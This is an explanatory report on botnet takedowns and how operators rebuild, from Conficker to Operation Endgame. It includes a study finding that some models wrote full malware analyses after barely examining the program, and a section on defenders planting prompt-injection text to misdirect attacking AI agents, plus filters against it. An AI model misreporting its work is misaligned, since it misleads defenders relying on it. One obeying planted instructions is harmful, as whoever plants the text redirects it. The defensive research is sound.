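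That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because a rival product had received a major upgrade a few months earlier, and SpyCloud, which sells data about stolen passwords, accepts that customers may have preferred it. The size of the decline is also uncertain. SpyCloud counted a few hundred StealC victims a day by late spring, while Microsoft linked StealC and its companion Amadey to more than 140,000 infected computers in two weeks of May, but the two companies were not measuring the same thing. Still, publishing a flaw in a rented criminal product can drive away its customers, and that effect is not counted in the calculation for ransomware victims.

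### How far language models have sped up the work

Microsoft used its Copilot assistant to analyse StealC and Amadey before the 2026 takedown. Copilot helped investigators write a script to decrypt hidden text in the files and find the server addresses inside. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) says this took minutes instead of "hours or days", and that the analysis revealed that the two programs relied on the same infrastructure. VentureBeat claims that AI cut months of analysis to a few weeks in the 2025 takedown of DanaBot, another malware service. Neither source gives a measured comparison, and Microsoft was describing its own product, while the VentureBeat article promotes CrowdStrike's.

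*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test by academic researchers. They gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. Each model worked on its own with the same professional disassembler and tried each program five times. The researchers marked every written analysis against seven points that a good answer should cover, such as how the program encrypted its data.

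Three models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, did about as well as the ten best people on each task. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while those people took 75 minutes on one task and 47 on the other, so the models were 7.2 and 4.2 times faster. The gain over an ordinary analyst may be larger, since the researchers chose the ten people partly for their speed.

The other six models did worse. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model had barely looked at the program but still wrote a full analysis. A defender who trusted such an analysis might register the wrong domain or release a tool that damages files. Large programs are also a problem, because the best models tended to fetch a lot of code and keep it all in their working memory. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 2% and 39% of them, depending on the group, were too large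 even for a memory of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Results from two small programs can't give a general figure for the speed-up. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48 studies, but their results are hard to combine because the tasks and evaluation methods differ. Faster analysis also shortens only one part of a takedown. If analysis takes two weeks of a ten-month operation, a sevenfold speed-up saves 12 days.

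Faster analysis matters more when a flaw will soon disappear, as with Emotet. But criminals can use the same models to check their own code before release or to reverse engineer a published decryptor. Wosar estimated in 2021 that a repair would take 24 hours, but repairs may now be faster.

### Taking an AI agent apart

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Analysts who capture a harness can read it much as they would read StealC, and may find server addresses, passwords, the agent's tools and its operator's instructions. The harness can also contain bugs. If an overlong file name crashes the harness, it will crash every copy of that version, however capable the model is, unless the agent can repair its own harness.

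The model's files, by contrast, contain billions of numbers, which the computer combines with the text the agent has received so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. An analyst could find the line in WannaCry that handled a successful connection, but no line in the model's files gives the agent's response to losing a server. Researchers can identify some of the concepts that a model's internal calculations represent, but they cannot use these to list everything the model might do. If the agent writes down a plan as it works, defenders who seize the notes can read it, but the agent may change the plan after its next setback.

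If the agent uses an open-weight model, defenders can instead run a copy in a simulation of the agent's situation and watch what it does. Suppose defenders run 100 simulations in which the AI agent from the Lantern example loses its server. The agent opens an account with a file-sharing service in 60 runs, tries a backup address in 30 and waits in 10. Defenders can prepare for all three responses, but they still don't know which one a particular agent will choose.

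They may also miss a rare response. If the agent does something unexpected 1% of the time, the chance of not seeing this in 100 independent runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. But if 1,000 infected computers each run their own agent, about ten will respond that way. One may be enough if it finds a working route and can pass it to the others.

Defenders can easily run the agent many times, but recreating its situation is harder. Its next action depends on its instructions, its stored notes and everything it has seen on the victim's network, and defenders may have only some of this. If the agent uses a downloaded model, the attacker may have trained it further, making it behave differently from the public version. If it uses a commercial model, defenders need access to the same version and probably the developer's help.

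The results of Doria and colleagues show that repeated runs can vary widely. The researchers set the models' "temperature" to zero, which tells a model to choose the most probable token every time and should remove most of the randomness. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's five attempts at one program averaged 2.2 points out of seven, with a standard deviation of 2.2. GPT-5.5 Pro scored six on all five attempts at the other program. A stronger model may therefore get more predictable scores, although equal scores do not mean that it took the same steps. These were analysis tasks in a fixed setting, and an agent on a live network would face more variation.

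### Planting text to mislead an attacking model

Copies of the same model may share weaknesses that defenders can exploit without predicting everything the model will do. The most studied weakness is prompt injection. A model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of files or web pages as text, and it may follow an instruction hidden in those contents. Attackers normally use this against companies' AI assistants, but a defender can also plant instructions where an attacking agent will read them.

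*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) presents a system of this kind called Mantis. It sets up decoy services that look vulnerable and, when an attacking agent connects, adds instructions to the reply that are hidden from human operators. The instructions can send the agent after useless targets or try to turn it against the attacker's computer. Striking back this way raises legal questions and could harm an innocent victim if the agent is running on a hijacked machine. Proofpoint told The Hacker News, in *Amadey and StealC Malware* (2026), that it does not take part in "hacking back".

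The wording of the planted text matters a great deal. In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), researchers hid instructions in the greeting that a server sends to anyone who scans it. They first imitated the format of the agents' own reasoning, then tried long warnings that the attack was immoral and illegal. The agents ignored both, even after the researchers used software to improve the wording. Both of these studies date from October 2024, so their results may not apply to the models attackers can use now.

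Attackers can also protect their agents with methods that companies developed for legitimate agents. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes filters that detect planted instructions and markers that separate trusted text from untrusted text. In *PromptArmor* (2025), a second model reads incoming material and removes suspicious instructions before the agent sees them. Planted text succeeded in 55% of attacks on an undefended agent that used GPT-4.1. The researchers found that even a vulnerable model could detect planted text accurately when asked to look for it. An attacker could add this kind of filter to the harness without changing the model.

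Defenders therefore face the same choice about secrecy as they do with a ransomware flaw. If they publish wording that works, more organisations can use it, but attackers can test their filters against it. They can keep the wording private and test it on a downloaded model, but the test will only show how often it works. Text that stopped the agent in 95 of 100 test runs would leave about 50 of Lantern's 1,000 agents running, whereas WannaCry's check stopped every new copy of the original file that could reach the domain.

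## Preparing a takedown before the operators can react

Fixed code follows the same rules each time it runs, so defenders who have read it can block addresses the malware has not used yet and choose the day of the takedown before the operators suspect anything. The operators can start changing the code as soon as they notice trouble, so defenders try to finish most of their work before then.

### Domain names computed from the date

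Older botnet programs usually carried a short list of fixed addresses, and defenders who extracted the list could ask the companies responsible to shut down every address on it. Malware writers responded with the domain generation algorithm, a routine that computes a new list of web domains at regular intervals, usually from the date. The bots and the operator run the same routine, so they get the same list without communicating. To give an order, the operator registers one domain on the current list and points it to a server.

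A toy version takes the day of the month, multiplies it by 21, adds 7 and keeps the last two digits. It repeats these steps on each result to get a series of numbers, then divides each number by 26 and turns the remainder into a letter, with 0 as "a". On the 13th the series starts 80, 87, 34, 21, 48, which spells "cjivw". On the 14th the same rule gives "bcrcx". The names look random, but anyone who knows the rule can work out the name for any day.

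Defenders who recover the rule that generates the domain names can register the names first and point them at a sinkhole, so that infected machines report to the defenders. But they have to hold every name for as long as the machines stay infected, because the operator needs only one that works. The security company FireEye tried this in late 2008 against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, FireEye held the botnet for about two weeks, ran short of money for the registrations, and lost it to its operators again.

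### Conficker's 250 names a day

Conficker, a worm that entered computers through a flaw in Windows, appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch. It infected millions of machines whose owners had not installed the patch. Its first version generated 250 domain names a day and tried them every three hours.

*A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* describes how Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran removed two layers of disguise from the Conficker file and read the routine that generated its domain names. Conficker got the date from a popular website, such as Google or Baidu, and used fixed arithmetic to turn it into a seed, the starting number for a generator that always produces the same series from the same seed. The series determined each name's length, its letters and which of five endings it had, such as .com or .org. Every copy that ran on a given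 day therefore produced the same 250 names.

Defenders who registered the domain names Conficker contacted could count the infected machines and keep the worm's author from reaching them. They could not use the same channel to send a program that removed the worm, because Conficker ran a downloaded file only if it was signed with a private key that presumably only the author had.

At first, researchers bought the names themselves. A second version of Conficker, released in late December, added its own daily list of 250 names, bringing the total to 500 a day. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the cost at thousands of dollars a day, with no foreseeable end. In early February 2009 the researchers joined with Microsoft, ICANN (which coordinates the internet's domain names) and the registries (which keep the master list of names for each ending). ICANN waived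 its fees. The partners later became known as the Conficker Working Group. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes their routine. Researchers computed the lists in advance and sent each registry its share, and the registries stopped anyone else from registering those names.

Some domains on Conficker's lists already had innocent owners. The list for 13 March included one that belonged to Southwest Airlines, and traffic from millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed it. The defenders had the list early, so the airline had time to redirect the domain to one of the defenders' sinkholes.

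By the time the group announced itself on 12 February, it had secured every name for the next ten days. The malware's author had clearly been following the defenders' work and quickly released new versions.

| Version | First seen | Names computed each day | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 250 | 8 |
| C | 4 March 2009 | 50,000 | 110 |

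Conficker B++ arrived four days after the announcement and could receive updates without contacting any of the listed domains. C was largely a new program, and *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) estimated that it kept as little as 15% of B's code. It added a peer-to-peer channel through which infected machines could pass signed files to each other. Most of the domain endings it used were national, with their own registries and laws, so blocking its domains required paperwork in well over a hundred countries and territories.

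### The reply of 50,000 names

This reply was also fixed code, and it gave the defenders notice because the date C would start using its new list, 1 April, was written into the program. Researchers had published an analysis by 8 March. The Rendon Group's interviewees thought that if the analysis had taken six months, it would have come far too late. The defenders had about three weeks to persuade registries around the world, some of which would not block names without a court order. Piscitello points out that when the list changes daily, waiting even one day for a court can hold up the response.

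The longer list also made a single missed name less damaging. Machines with the earlier versions tried all 250 names, so one name that the defenders missed could let the author reach every machine that was online. The group missed two names, on 10 and 17 March, and more machines were soon running C. Nearly a million eventually switched to it. A machine with C, by contrast, picked 500 of the 50,000 names at random each day and tried each of them once. Symantec calculated that one registered name would therefore reach only about 1% of the machines directly.

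If the defenders leave m names open and the author registers them all, the share of machines that find at least one of them in a day is:

1 − (1 − m/50,000)⁵⁰⁰

If one name were left open, 1% of the machines would reach it, as Symantec found. But Conficker C chose among 116 domain endings (some countries had more than one), so each ending received about 430 names a day. The defence therefore needed every registry to cooperate. If a single registry refused and the malware's author registered all 430 names, about 99% of the machines would reach at least one.

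The Rendon Group reports that the defenders blocked every name on 1 April and that nothing happened. It also reports that a few registries thought blocking would break their national laws, so the block may have been incomplete. The malware's author did not test the block. A week later, another version spread through the peer-to-peer channel to machines running C and installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. Some of the defenders had suspected all along that the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up their time.

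Members of the group said their main success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet. This is fair for the machines with earlier versions, which were the large majority, but the author did reach those with C. The author released nothing more after April 2009, though it is hard to know how much of this was due to the blocking, since the publicity may also have been a reason. The owners of millions of computers did not remove the worm, and the registries had to keep blocking names. Some national registries eventually stopped blocking C's list.

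Conficker's author could see much of the defence being built. The group publicised its plan, and by late March its main mailing list had at least 300 subscribers. Some members feared the author might be one of them. Because each version's code was fixed, the defenders could prepare for what it would do, but the author also learned from their preparations what the next version had to overcome. Piscitello's judgement that blocking names registry by registry does not scale has held up for that contest, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a botnet whose operators stay silent.

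Long lists have a drawback for operators too, because machines that look up thousands of non-existent names are easy to notice. Verisign's *Industry Insights* (2021) describes a botnet that sent Verisign, which runs .com, up to 27.5 billion queries a day, about a tenth of the company's traffic. Between December 2020 and January 2021, Verisign pointed 1,479 of the botnet's names at sinkholes, and more than 25 billion of the daily queries stopped. It kept about a tenth of the names out of the sinkholes as a control group.

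### Six million names for Necurs

Eleven years after Conficker, defenders predicted a botnet's domain names on a much larger scale and without announcing it first. The botnet, Necurs, sent spam and installed other criminals' malware. On 5 March 2020 a US court gave Microsoft control of Necurs's American infrastructure, and five days later the company made the operation public. Microsoft's *New action to disrupt world’s largest online criminal network* says that its investigators had worked out how Necurs generated domains and predicted over six million that it would create in the next 25 months. Microsoft reported these domains to registries around the world so that they could be blocked. The operation involved partners in 35 countries and followed eight years of tracking and planning.

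Bitsight had studied Necurs with Microsoft since 2017. Its *Joint Effort with Microsoft to Disrupt Massive Criminal Botnet Necurs* reports that the malware's main algorithm combined the date with a seed stored in the file to produce 2,048 domain names every four days. One seed would produce about 390,000 names over 25 months. The total of six million must therefore come from many seeds, presumably because Necurs was a family of botnets that each used different ones.

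*Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet*, by Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks infected computers, explains the legal side. Microsoft did not know the operators' names, but it could bring a civil case against unnamed defendants and ask for a court order in their absence. The operators therefore had no hearing at which they might have learned of the plan. The order bound five registries in the United States, and another 22 national registries agreed to act voluntarily.

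Redirecting the infected machines to sinkholes took far fewer domain names than blocking the operators. A Necurs machine tried the names on its list until a server answered correctly, so one sinkhole name on each list could be enough. Shadowserver estimated that defenders would need to register only about a thousand names a year. In the first days the sinkholes received connections from around 155,000 internet addresses a day, and Shadowserver passed the details to national response teams and network owners.

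But blocking the names closed only part of the command channel. According to Bitsight, Necurs first tried server addresses written into its file. If those failed, it tried some fixed names ending in .bit and then the generated list. A peer-to-peer network ran all the time and could also supply new server addresses. The .bit names were a particular problem because their records sit in a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers, and no registry can delete them. abuse.ch's *bit* found a different botnet's .bit domain still working after almost nine months, longer than any other command domain its author could recall. About 86,000 of the six million predicted names also ended in .bit.

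The operation is good evidence that defenders can compute and block two years of future addresses, but it did little to test whether the block would have stopped people still trying to use the botnet, because Necurs had been idle since March 2019. Bitsight estimated that two million infected machines were still waiting for commands, but criminals had largely moved to other services, Emotet in particular.

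### Emotet's replacement file

Emotet faced a more complete operation in January 2021. Police did not have to predict its servers, because they got inside them.

Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers in tiers, some managing infected machines, some spreading the malware and some serving other gangs that paid for access. ITPro reported that mapping them took nearly two years. JD Supra's *U.S. Takes Part in Multinational Efforts to Disrupt Netwalker Ransomware and Emotet*, citing the FBI's warrant application, recounts that foreign police working with the FBI gained access to servers that distributed Emotet. They used those servers to identify the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. The criminals' own list of victims was probably more complete than any that defenders could have built by watching from outside.

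Authorities from eight countries then acted in the same week. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) says they took control of the servers and brought the network down "from the inside", redirecting infected machines to police-controlled servers. Police also searched properties in Ukraine.

Around 26 January, police replaced the Emotet program on some of the seized servers with their own file, which infected machines downloaded as an ordinary update. The file cut the machines off from the criminals and was set to uninstall Emotet after 25 April. Malware Devil (2021) explains that analysts first read the date as 25 March because the code counts months from zero. Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) credits Germany's federal police with making the module. The three-month delay probably gave organisations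 time to find infected machines and look for anything else the criminals had installed, since the police file removed only Emotet.

This worked because the infected machines could not verify who had sent the update. They accepted the file because it came from their usual servers, which the police now controlled. Machines infected with Conficker would have rejected the same file because it lacked the signature of Conficker's author. An operator who checked the new version by hand would have seen the difference at once, but by then the operators had lost the channel they needed to send the bots new instructions.

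Emotet was not removed from all infected devices, although Tech Newsday reported on 26 April that it had been. A computer had to be switched on and connected to receive the file. In an FBI affidavit of 22 February (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021), an agent reported that thousands of recently infected American computers had not yet received it, and asked a court for permission to search them remotely. Those computers were still cut off from most of the old servers. But the developers were largely free to start again, and Emotet returned that November.

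Police have since used the method against Qakbot, a similar program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes an operation in which officers made infected computers download an uninstaller. Qakbot too was back on the list of targets by 2025.

### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame has turned takedowns of this kind into a continuing programme. Police and prosecutors attack several malware services in a single week, rather than one botnet, then return some months later for others. They concentrate on programs that give criminals their first access to a victim or steal the victim's passwords, because one such program may supply many ransomware gangs. The rounds are coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust, which helps prosecutors work across borders.

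*Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) gives the results for May 2025. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) and *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) give the results for the next two rounds.

| Round | Servers | Domains | Main targets | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about 300 | 650 | Seven programs, including DanaBot, Qakbot and Trickbot | 20 arrest warrants, €3.5 million in cryptocurrency seized |
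| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and a botnet | 11 searches, one arrest in Greece |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | SocGholish, StealC and Amadey | 27 million sets of stolen data recovered |

The agencies divide the work by legal power as much as by skill. National police and prosecutors carry out the seizures, searches and arrests, since only they have authority in their own territory. In Germany, for example, the Federal Criminal Police Office and a cybercrime unit of the Frankfurt prosecutors do this. Eurojust brings the national authorities together beforehand to plan, and during the November 2025 round it sent an expert to deal with judicial requests on the spot. If a server turns out to be in another country, the request can go to a prosecutor who is already involved. Europol passes information between the police forces, traces cryptocurrency and compares evidence across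 investigations. Security companies supply much of the technical analysis, as Proofpoint and Microsoft did for StealC.

The totals show how much police seized but not how much the criminals had left. A thousand servers might be nearly all of one service or a replaceable tenth of another, and none of the releases gives the size of the whole service. The drop from 650 domains to 20 between two rounds reflects how the targeted programs found their servers and has little to do with how much damage police did. DanaBot was back within months of the May 2025 round. Endgame does show that several countries can prepare dozens of legal steps and carry them out in the same week, apparently without the targets finding out in time to move.

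### How fast a map of servers goes out of date

Whether such preparation pays depends on how often the criminals change servers. A simple model can illustrate this, though the numbers in it are not measurements of any botnet. Suppose operators replace servers at random, and a server lasts τ days on average. The chance that a given server survives one more day is then roughly 1 − 1/τ. Over the T days between the defenders' last check of the map and the seizure, the share of the map that stays valid is:

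e^(−T/τ)

With a delay of 30 days, the results are:

| Average life of a server (τ) | Share of the map still valid |
|---|---|
| 180 days | 85% |
| 30 days | 37% |
| 1 day | practically none |

If a botnet has 300 servers that last 180 days on average, about 46 will have moved by the time police arrive. To keep 90% of their map of the servers accurate, defenders would have to act within about 19 days. They would have about three days if servers lasted 30 days on average, and two and a half hours if servers lasted one day.

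T is shorter than the whole investigation. Emotet's investigators presumably kept correcting their map, and what they learned about the network's structure stayed useful when individual servers changed. Investigators can sometimes use the malware itself to make these corrections. Lumen's *Casting light on the Necurs shadow* reports that Necurs machines usually checked in about every 20 minutes and that a server could reply with a list of new servers. A program that imitated an infected machine could have received the same list. Defenders can't remove the legal delay this way if a warrant has to name each server.

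The model's main fault is that it assumes operators replace servers at random. Real operators may leave everything alone for a year and then move it all in one night after a leak, making a map the formula puts at 85% useless. The model also counts all servers equally. Bitsight found that Necurs used cheap rented machines as an outer layer that passed messages to inner servers elsewhere. An operator can replace an outer machine every day and still depend on the same inner one for years. If police reach the inner server, it may not matter how much of the outer map has expired, as long as the operators have no other way to give the bots new addresses.

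### Fallback channels

That last condition is often the hard one. As another illustration, suppose a botnet has k separate channels, that defenders find and close each with probability p, and that success with one channel makes success with the others no more or less likely. They close all of them with probability:

p^k

If p, the probability that the defenders find any given channel, is 0.9, they have a 59% chance of finding all of five channels and a 12% chance of finding all of 20. To have a 90% chance of finding all 20, they would need a p of about 0.995. Extra channels are easy for the operator to add, and on these assumptions each one lowers the defenders' chance of finding them all.

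Conficker generated 250 domain names a day, and defenders had the full list nearly every day because one analysis of its code had given them the rule behind all the names. If they had needed to find each name separately, with a 90% chance for each, they would have found the full list about four times in a trillion. Because the same rule reveals every name, the names should be counted as one channel, not 250.

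The defenders still had to block every name on the list. If clerks and computers make one mistake per 10,000 names, they will block a list of 250 without error on about 97.5% of days, but a list of 50,000 on fewer than 1%. The longer list made the blocking harder to carry out, though it did nothing to hide the rule. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster because a whole registry agrees or refuses to cooperate.

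The formula also leaves out some of the operator's advantages. It counts a channel as closed once defenders find it, but defenders knew about Necurs's .bit names and couldn't close them because there was no registry to ask. It also keeps k fixed, although an operator who notices that one channel has closed can open another. So it matters whether the malware can add channels without the operator's help.

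Fixed malware can't switch to a new channel, but an AI agent might, like the one in the Lantern example that moved to a file-sharing service. Defenders can't compute in advance which accounts an agent will use on such a service. But the agent would still have a problem that Conficker's author had to solve. Machines that have lost all contact can find each other again only at a place that each can work out alone. Copies of an agent could agree on a place beforehand, but then the plan might be in the notes on any captured machine. Or they could rely on the model's tendency to choose the same place each time, but defenders could look for that place by running the model themselves. Agents that stay in touch can keep changing the plan, so defenders would have the best chance of using an old plan just after cutting every link at once.

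## How operators rebuild their servers after a seizure

Seizing a botnet's servers and domains cuts its operators off from the infected machines, at least temporarily. Unless police also arrest people or find the money, the operators keep their skills, source code, savings and backup systems. They usually also keep their customers and their access to victims' systems they have already broken into. How fast they return depends largely on which of these they still have.

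### What the operators keep

Skilled people are the hardest asset to replace, as Intel 471's *Recent Trickbot disruption operation likely to have only short-term impact* (2020) argues of TrickBot, a botnet whose operators had years of experience. The company expected the operators to have little trouble infecting new machines even if defenders cleaned every infected one, because several separate groups spread the malware for them.

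Malware source code can remain in use after its operators are arrested. In November 2015, Russian police arrested the operators of Dyre, a program that stole bank logins. TrickBot appeared the following year, and much of its code was similar. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at Check Point Research describe it as Dyre's successor. Operators who have the source code can put new server addresses into an existing program instead of writing another one.

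Operators with savings and spare equipment rebuild even faster. *Assessing the Aftermath* found that some operators of DDoS-for-hire sites, which sell attacks that flood other websites with traffic, had bought spare domains in advance. Others bought a new domain after the seizure and typically had a working site eight hours later. They announced the new address to customers in their Telegram channels, which the police had not seized.

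Operators can also keep their access to victims' networks after losing the botnet that provided it. TrickBot's operators installed a second tool, Cobalt Strike, on the networks of valuable victims. Intel 471's *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020) reports that this meant they could continue those break-ins while TrickBot's own servers were failing.

Most infected machines have no second tool, so the operators can regain control of them only if the machines can find the new servers. TrickBot had a fallback domain in EmerDNS, a naming system that, like the one behind Necurs's .bit names, has no registry that can delete an entry. The operators could point that domain at a new server and wait for the infected machines to reconnect.

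### TrickBot after October 2020

TrickBot also began as a program for stealing bank logins, and later delivered ransomware for other criminals. *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) put its size at more than a million machines. On 22 September 2020, its command servers began sending a false settings file that made each infected machine look for orders at its own address. Intel 471 first suspected a vigilante researcher but later attributed the sabotage to the US military's Cyber Command. The operators restored the correct settings within 24 hours. A second attempt on 1 October took them longer to undo.

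Machines that had already received the false file lost contact, but SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike saw this happen to only about 10,000, roughly 1% of Bajak's figure.

Microsoft then announced a court order against the servers on 12 October, three weeks before the US presidential election. The order seemed to achieve little at first. TrickBot's operators were listing 50 server addresses that day, and only four of them were on Microsoft's list. Intel 471 found 19 of the 50 working. Two days later, according to Intel 471's *That was quick* (2020), the Emotet botnet was installing TrickBot on machines it had infected.

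Microsoft kept returning to court as Trickbot's operators added new servers. Its *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) says that by 18 October the company and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 servers they first identified, and 58 of the 59 that the operators had tried to add. In some cases, Microsoft and its partners found a new server, worked out the legal route and shut it down in under three hours.

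The number of replacement servers working at any moment is roughly the number added per day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. The operators added 59 servers in about a week, or roughly eight a day. At that rate, about 56 would be working at a time if each lasted a week, but only about one if each lasted three hours. Microsoft probably took longer than three hours on average, and it could count only the servers it had found. Even so, the calculation shows why the repeated orders, which shortened the replacements' lives, did more than the first one.

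On 19 October, none of the servers listed in a new TrickBot sample responded. Intel 471's *Global Trickbot disruption operation shows promise* notes that a few others in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan still worked. By early November, Intel 471 judged that the disruption of TrickBot's servers had succeeded, but its operators were still carrying out ransomware attacks with another program, BazarLoader.

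TrickBot's operators also rewrote the malware. In *TrickBot is Dead. Long Live TrickBot!*, Arsene and Tudorica (2020) found a new version on 3 November that accepted updates only with a valid digital signature, which would make it harder for an outsider to send false ones. A version from 18 November no longer had this protection. Its command servers all appeared to be hijacked MikroTik routers, with an EmerDNS domain as a backup.

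The operators may have turned to routers in direct response to Microsoft's operation. The seven original servers that Microsoft had not yet disabled on 18 October were all hijacked devices of this kind. A hosting company can switch off a rented server, but an internet provider has to clean a customer's router without cutting off the customer. The operators needed little insight to move toward routers, since they could see which of their servers were still running.

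TrickBot remained large. Ladutska and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims in the 11 months after the takedown, and TrickBot topped their list of the most common malware in May, June and September 2021. These figures don't establish that it regained its former size. The count is a running total of the victims one company saw, so it can't be compared with an estimate of a million machines under control at once. TrickBot also ranked first partly because police had taken down Emotet in January 2021, which was the only larger botnet in 2020.

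By then the defenders had apparently stopped removing servers as quickly as they had in October 2020. TrickBot had used eight of its server addresses for at least five months each, in as many as 61 campaigns. Most of the addresses belonged to ordinary internet providers such as Charter and Vodafone, as one would expect if they were hijacked routers.

TrickBot's activity eventually declined after campaigns in November and December 2021. *TrickBot operators slowly abandon the botnet and replace it with Emotet* reports that Intel 471 thought the operators had probably dropped it because it was old and easy to detect. If so, the takedown was not solely responsible for TrickBot's end.

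### Emotet's return through TrickBot

Emotet's operators had much less to rebuild from. In January 2021, police sent infected machines a replacement file that cut them off from the operators and later removed the malware, so the operators needed new victims.

Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet using machines already infected with TrickBot. On 15 November 2021, nearly ten months after Emotet's takedown, those machines began installing Emotet. They then sent spam with infected documents, and Emotet was soon spreading to new victims without TrickBot's help. A year earlier, Emotet had helped TrickBot recover in the same way. Police had acted against both botnets, but each had been able to use the other to rebuild. This is a good argument for attacking several services in the same week, as Operation Endgame later did.

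Emotet's developers had used the break to improve the program. Ladutska and colleagues found that it now protected its communications with elliptic-curve cryptography instead of the older RSA method. It also scrambled the order of its instructions more thoroughly to slow analysts, and sometimes arrived as a fake installer for legitimate software. These changes made Emotet harder to study and detect, but they would not by themselves have kept police out of its servers.

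Once Emotet began to recover, it did so quickly. Within weeks its activity was at least half of what Check Point had seen in January 2021, and it was still rising in December. This doesn't show that Emotet had half as many machines as before, because a small botnet that sends a lot of spam can look as active as a large one that sends little.

### DanaBot's version 669

Operation Endgame's targets in May 2025 included DanaBot, a banking trojan that criminals could rent. Zscaler's *Operation Endgame 2.0* (2025) dates the announcement to 22 May. ZeroFox, a security company, reports that researchers saw a new version, numbered 669, on 10 November.

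DanaBot's operators had set up new command servers and new wallets for four cryptocurrencies, so they evidently intended to make money from the new version. According to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025), some of the servers had addresses on Tor, a network that conceals where a server is. Police who know a server's Tor address don't necessarily know which hosting company to approach. The operators also used "backconnect" nodes, relays through which they could control infected machines. ZeroFox describes the combination of ordinary and Tor addresses as a change from earlier versions.

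The discovery of version 669 doesn't show how far DanaBot recovered, and nobody appears to have published a count of the machines infected after its return. *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (Paganini, 2025) describes command servers that were already in use in a campaign, so the return was more than a test. But old copies that had only the seized addresses would not have found the new servers, so the operators may have had to infect new machines.

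### Three malware networks followed for a year

Security companies reported these returns after noticing that a botnet was back, so the reports overrepresent operators who succeeded. Ife and colleagues chose their three networks because police had acted against them, whether or not the networks recovered. Their records of 81.5 million downloads included the server each file came from, so they could see operators change their delivery servers.

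The network that grew during the sinkhole campaign belonged to Dridex, another program that stole bank logins. Police arrested one of its operators in August 2015 and British police ran a sinkhole in September, so the remaining operators had some warning. During the next campaign, which US authorities led from October to December, they used more servers, including many more in the United States. At its widest, the delivery network covered 35 countries.

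Dridex kept growing after the sinkhole until the end of February 2016, then shrank for reasons that are unclear from the data. The researchers suggest that the growth may have been defiance, the term criminologists use when offenders respond to enforcement by offending more. They also suggest that the sinkhole may have covered only the servers that controlled infected machines, not the servers that delivered the malware to new ones.

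The Upatre network, which had delivered Dyre to victims, shrank. Until the arrests in Moscow, its operators relied on email services with servers in many countries. In April 2016 they switched to Russian domains, probably produced by a domain generation algorithm. On one day the researchers found 139 of these domains, all leading to the same group of server addresses. This setup may have given the operators more control, but it was also more centralised, and centralised networks are usually easier to seize.

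Dorkbot's operators moved their main download server from Germany to Poland three weeks before the takedown. Afterwards they moved it to France, the Netherlands and back to France, but these moves may only have been a continuation of their earlier practice rather than a response to the takedown.

### Seizing websites that sell attacks

*Assessing the Aftermath* has stronger evidence about what seizures achieved, because its researchers worked with police before and after them. They tested DDoS-for-hire sites every week and ranked them by size, and the police used the results to choose targets. Visitors to the seized domains landed on a warning page run by the researchers, so the researchers could count the visits. They also had four separate sources of data on attacks.

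In the first wave, on 14 December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 sites, about half of those operating at the time. The second wave, on 5 May 2023, hit 11 sites, nine of which had also been hit in the first.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites seized | 48 | 11 |
| Sites that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on the number of attacks | Fell by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No significant effect |

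The sites came back much faster than their customers did. Most of the operators who returned in December changed only the ending of their domain name, such as .com, yet the new domains drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Some former customers never found the new address, and others may have been afraid to use it. Britain's National Crime Agency had made customers more suspicious by setting up fake attack sites that warned people who registered that they were breaking the law.

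The fall in attacks was temporary, although visits to the seized sites and their replacements stayed low. Weekly attacks recorded by one set of decoy servers, which log attackers looking for machines to misuse, dropped from about 45,000 to 25,000, then rose above their original level by February. New sites probably took over some of the demand. Two sites that claimed more than half of all attacks also survived both waves of seizures.

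Even six weeks may overstate what the police achieved. Attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the four sources showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers allowed for seasonal changes in their statistical model, but still regard the fall after the first wave as an upper limit on that wave's effect.

### Whether operators learn or wear out

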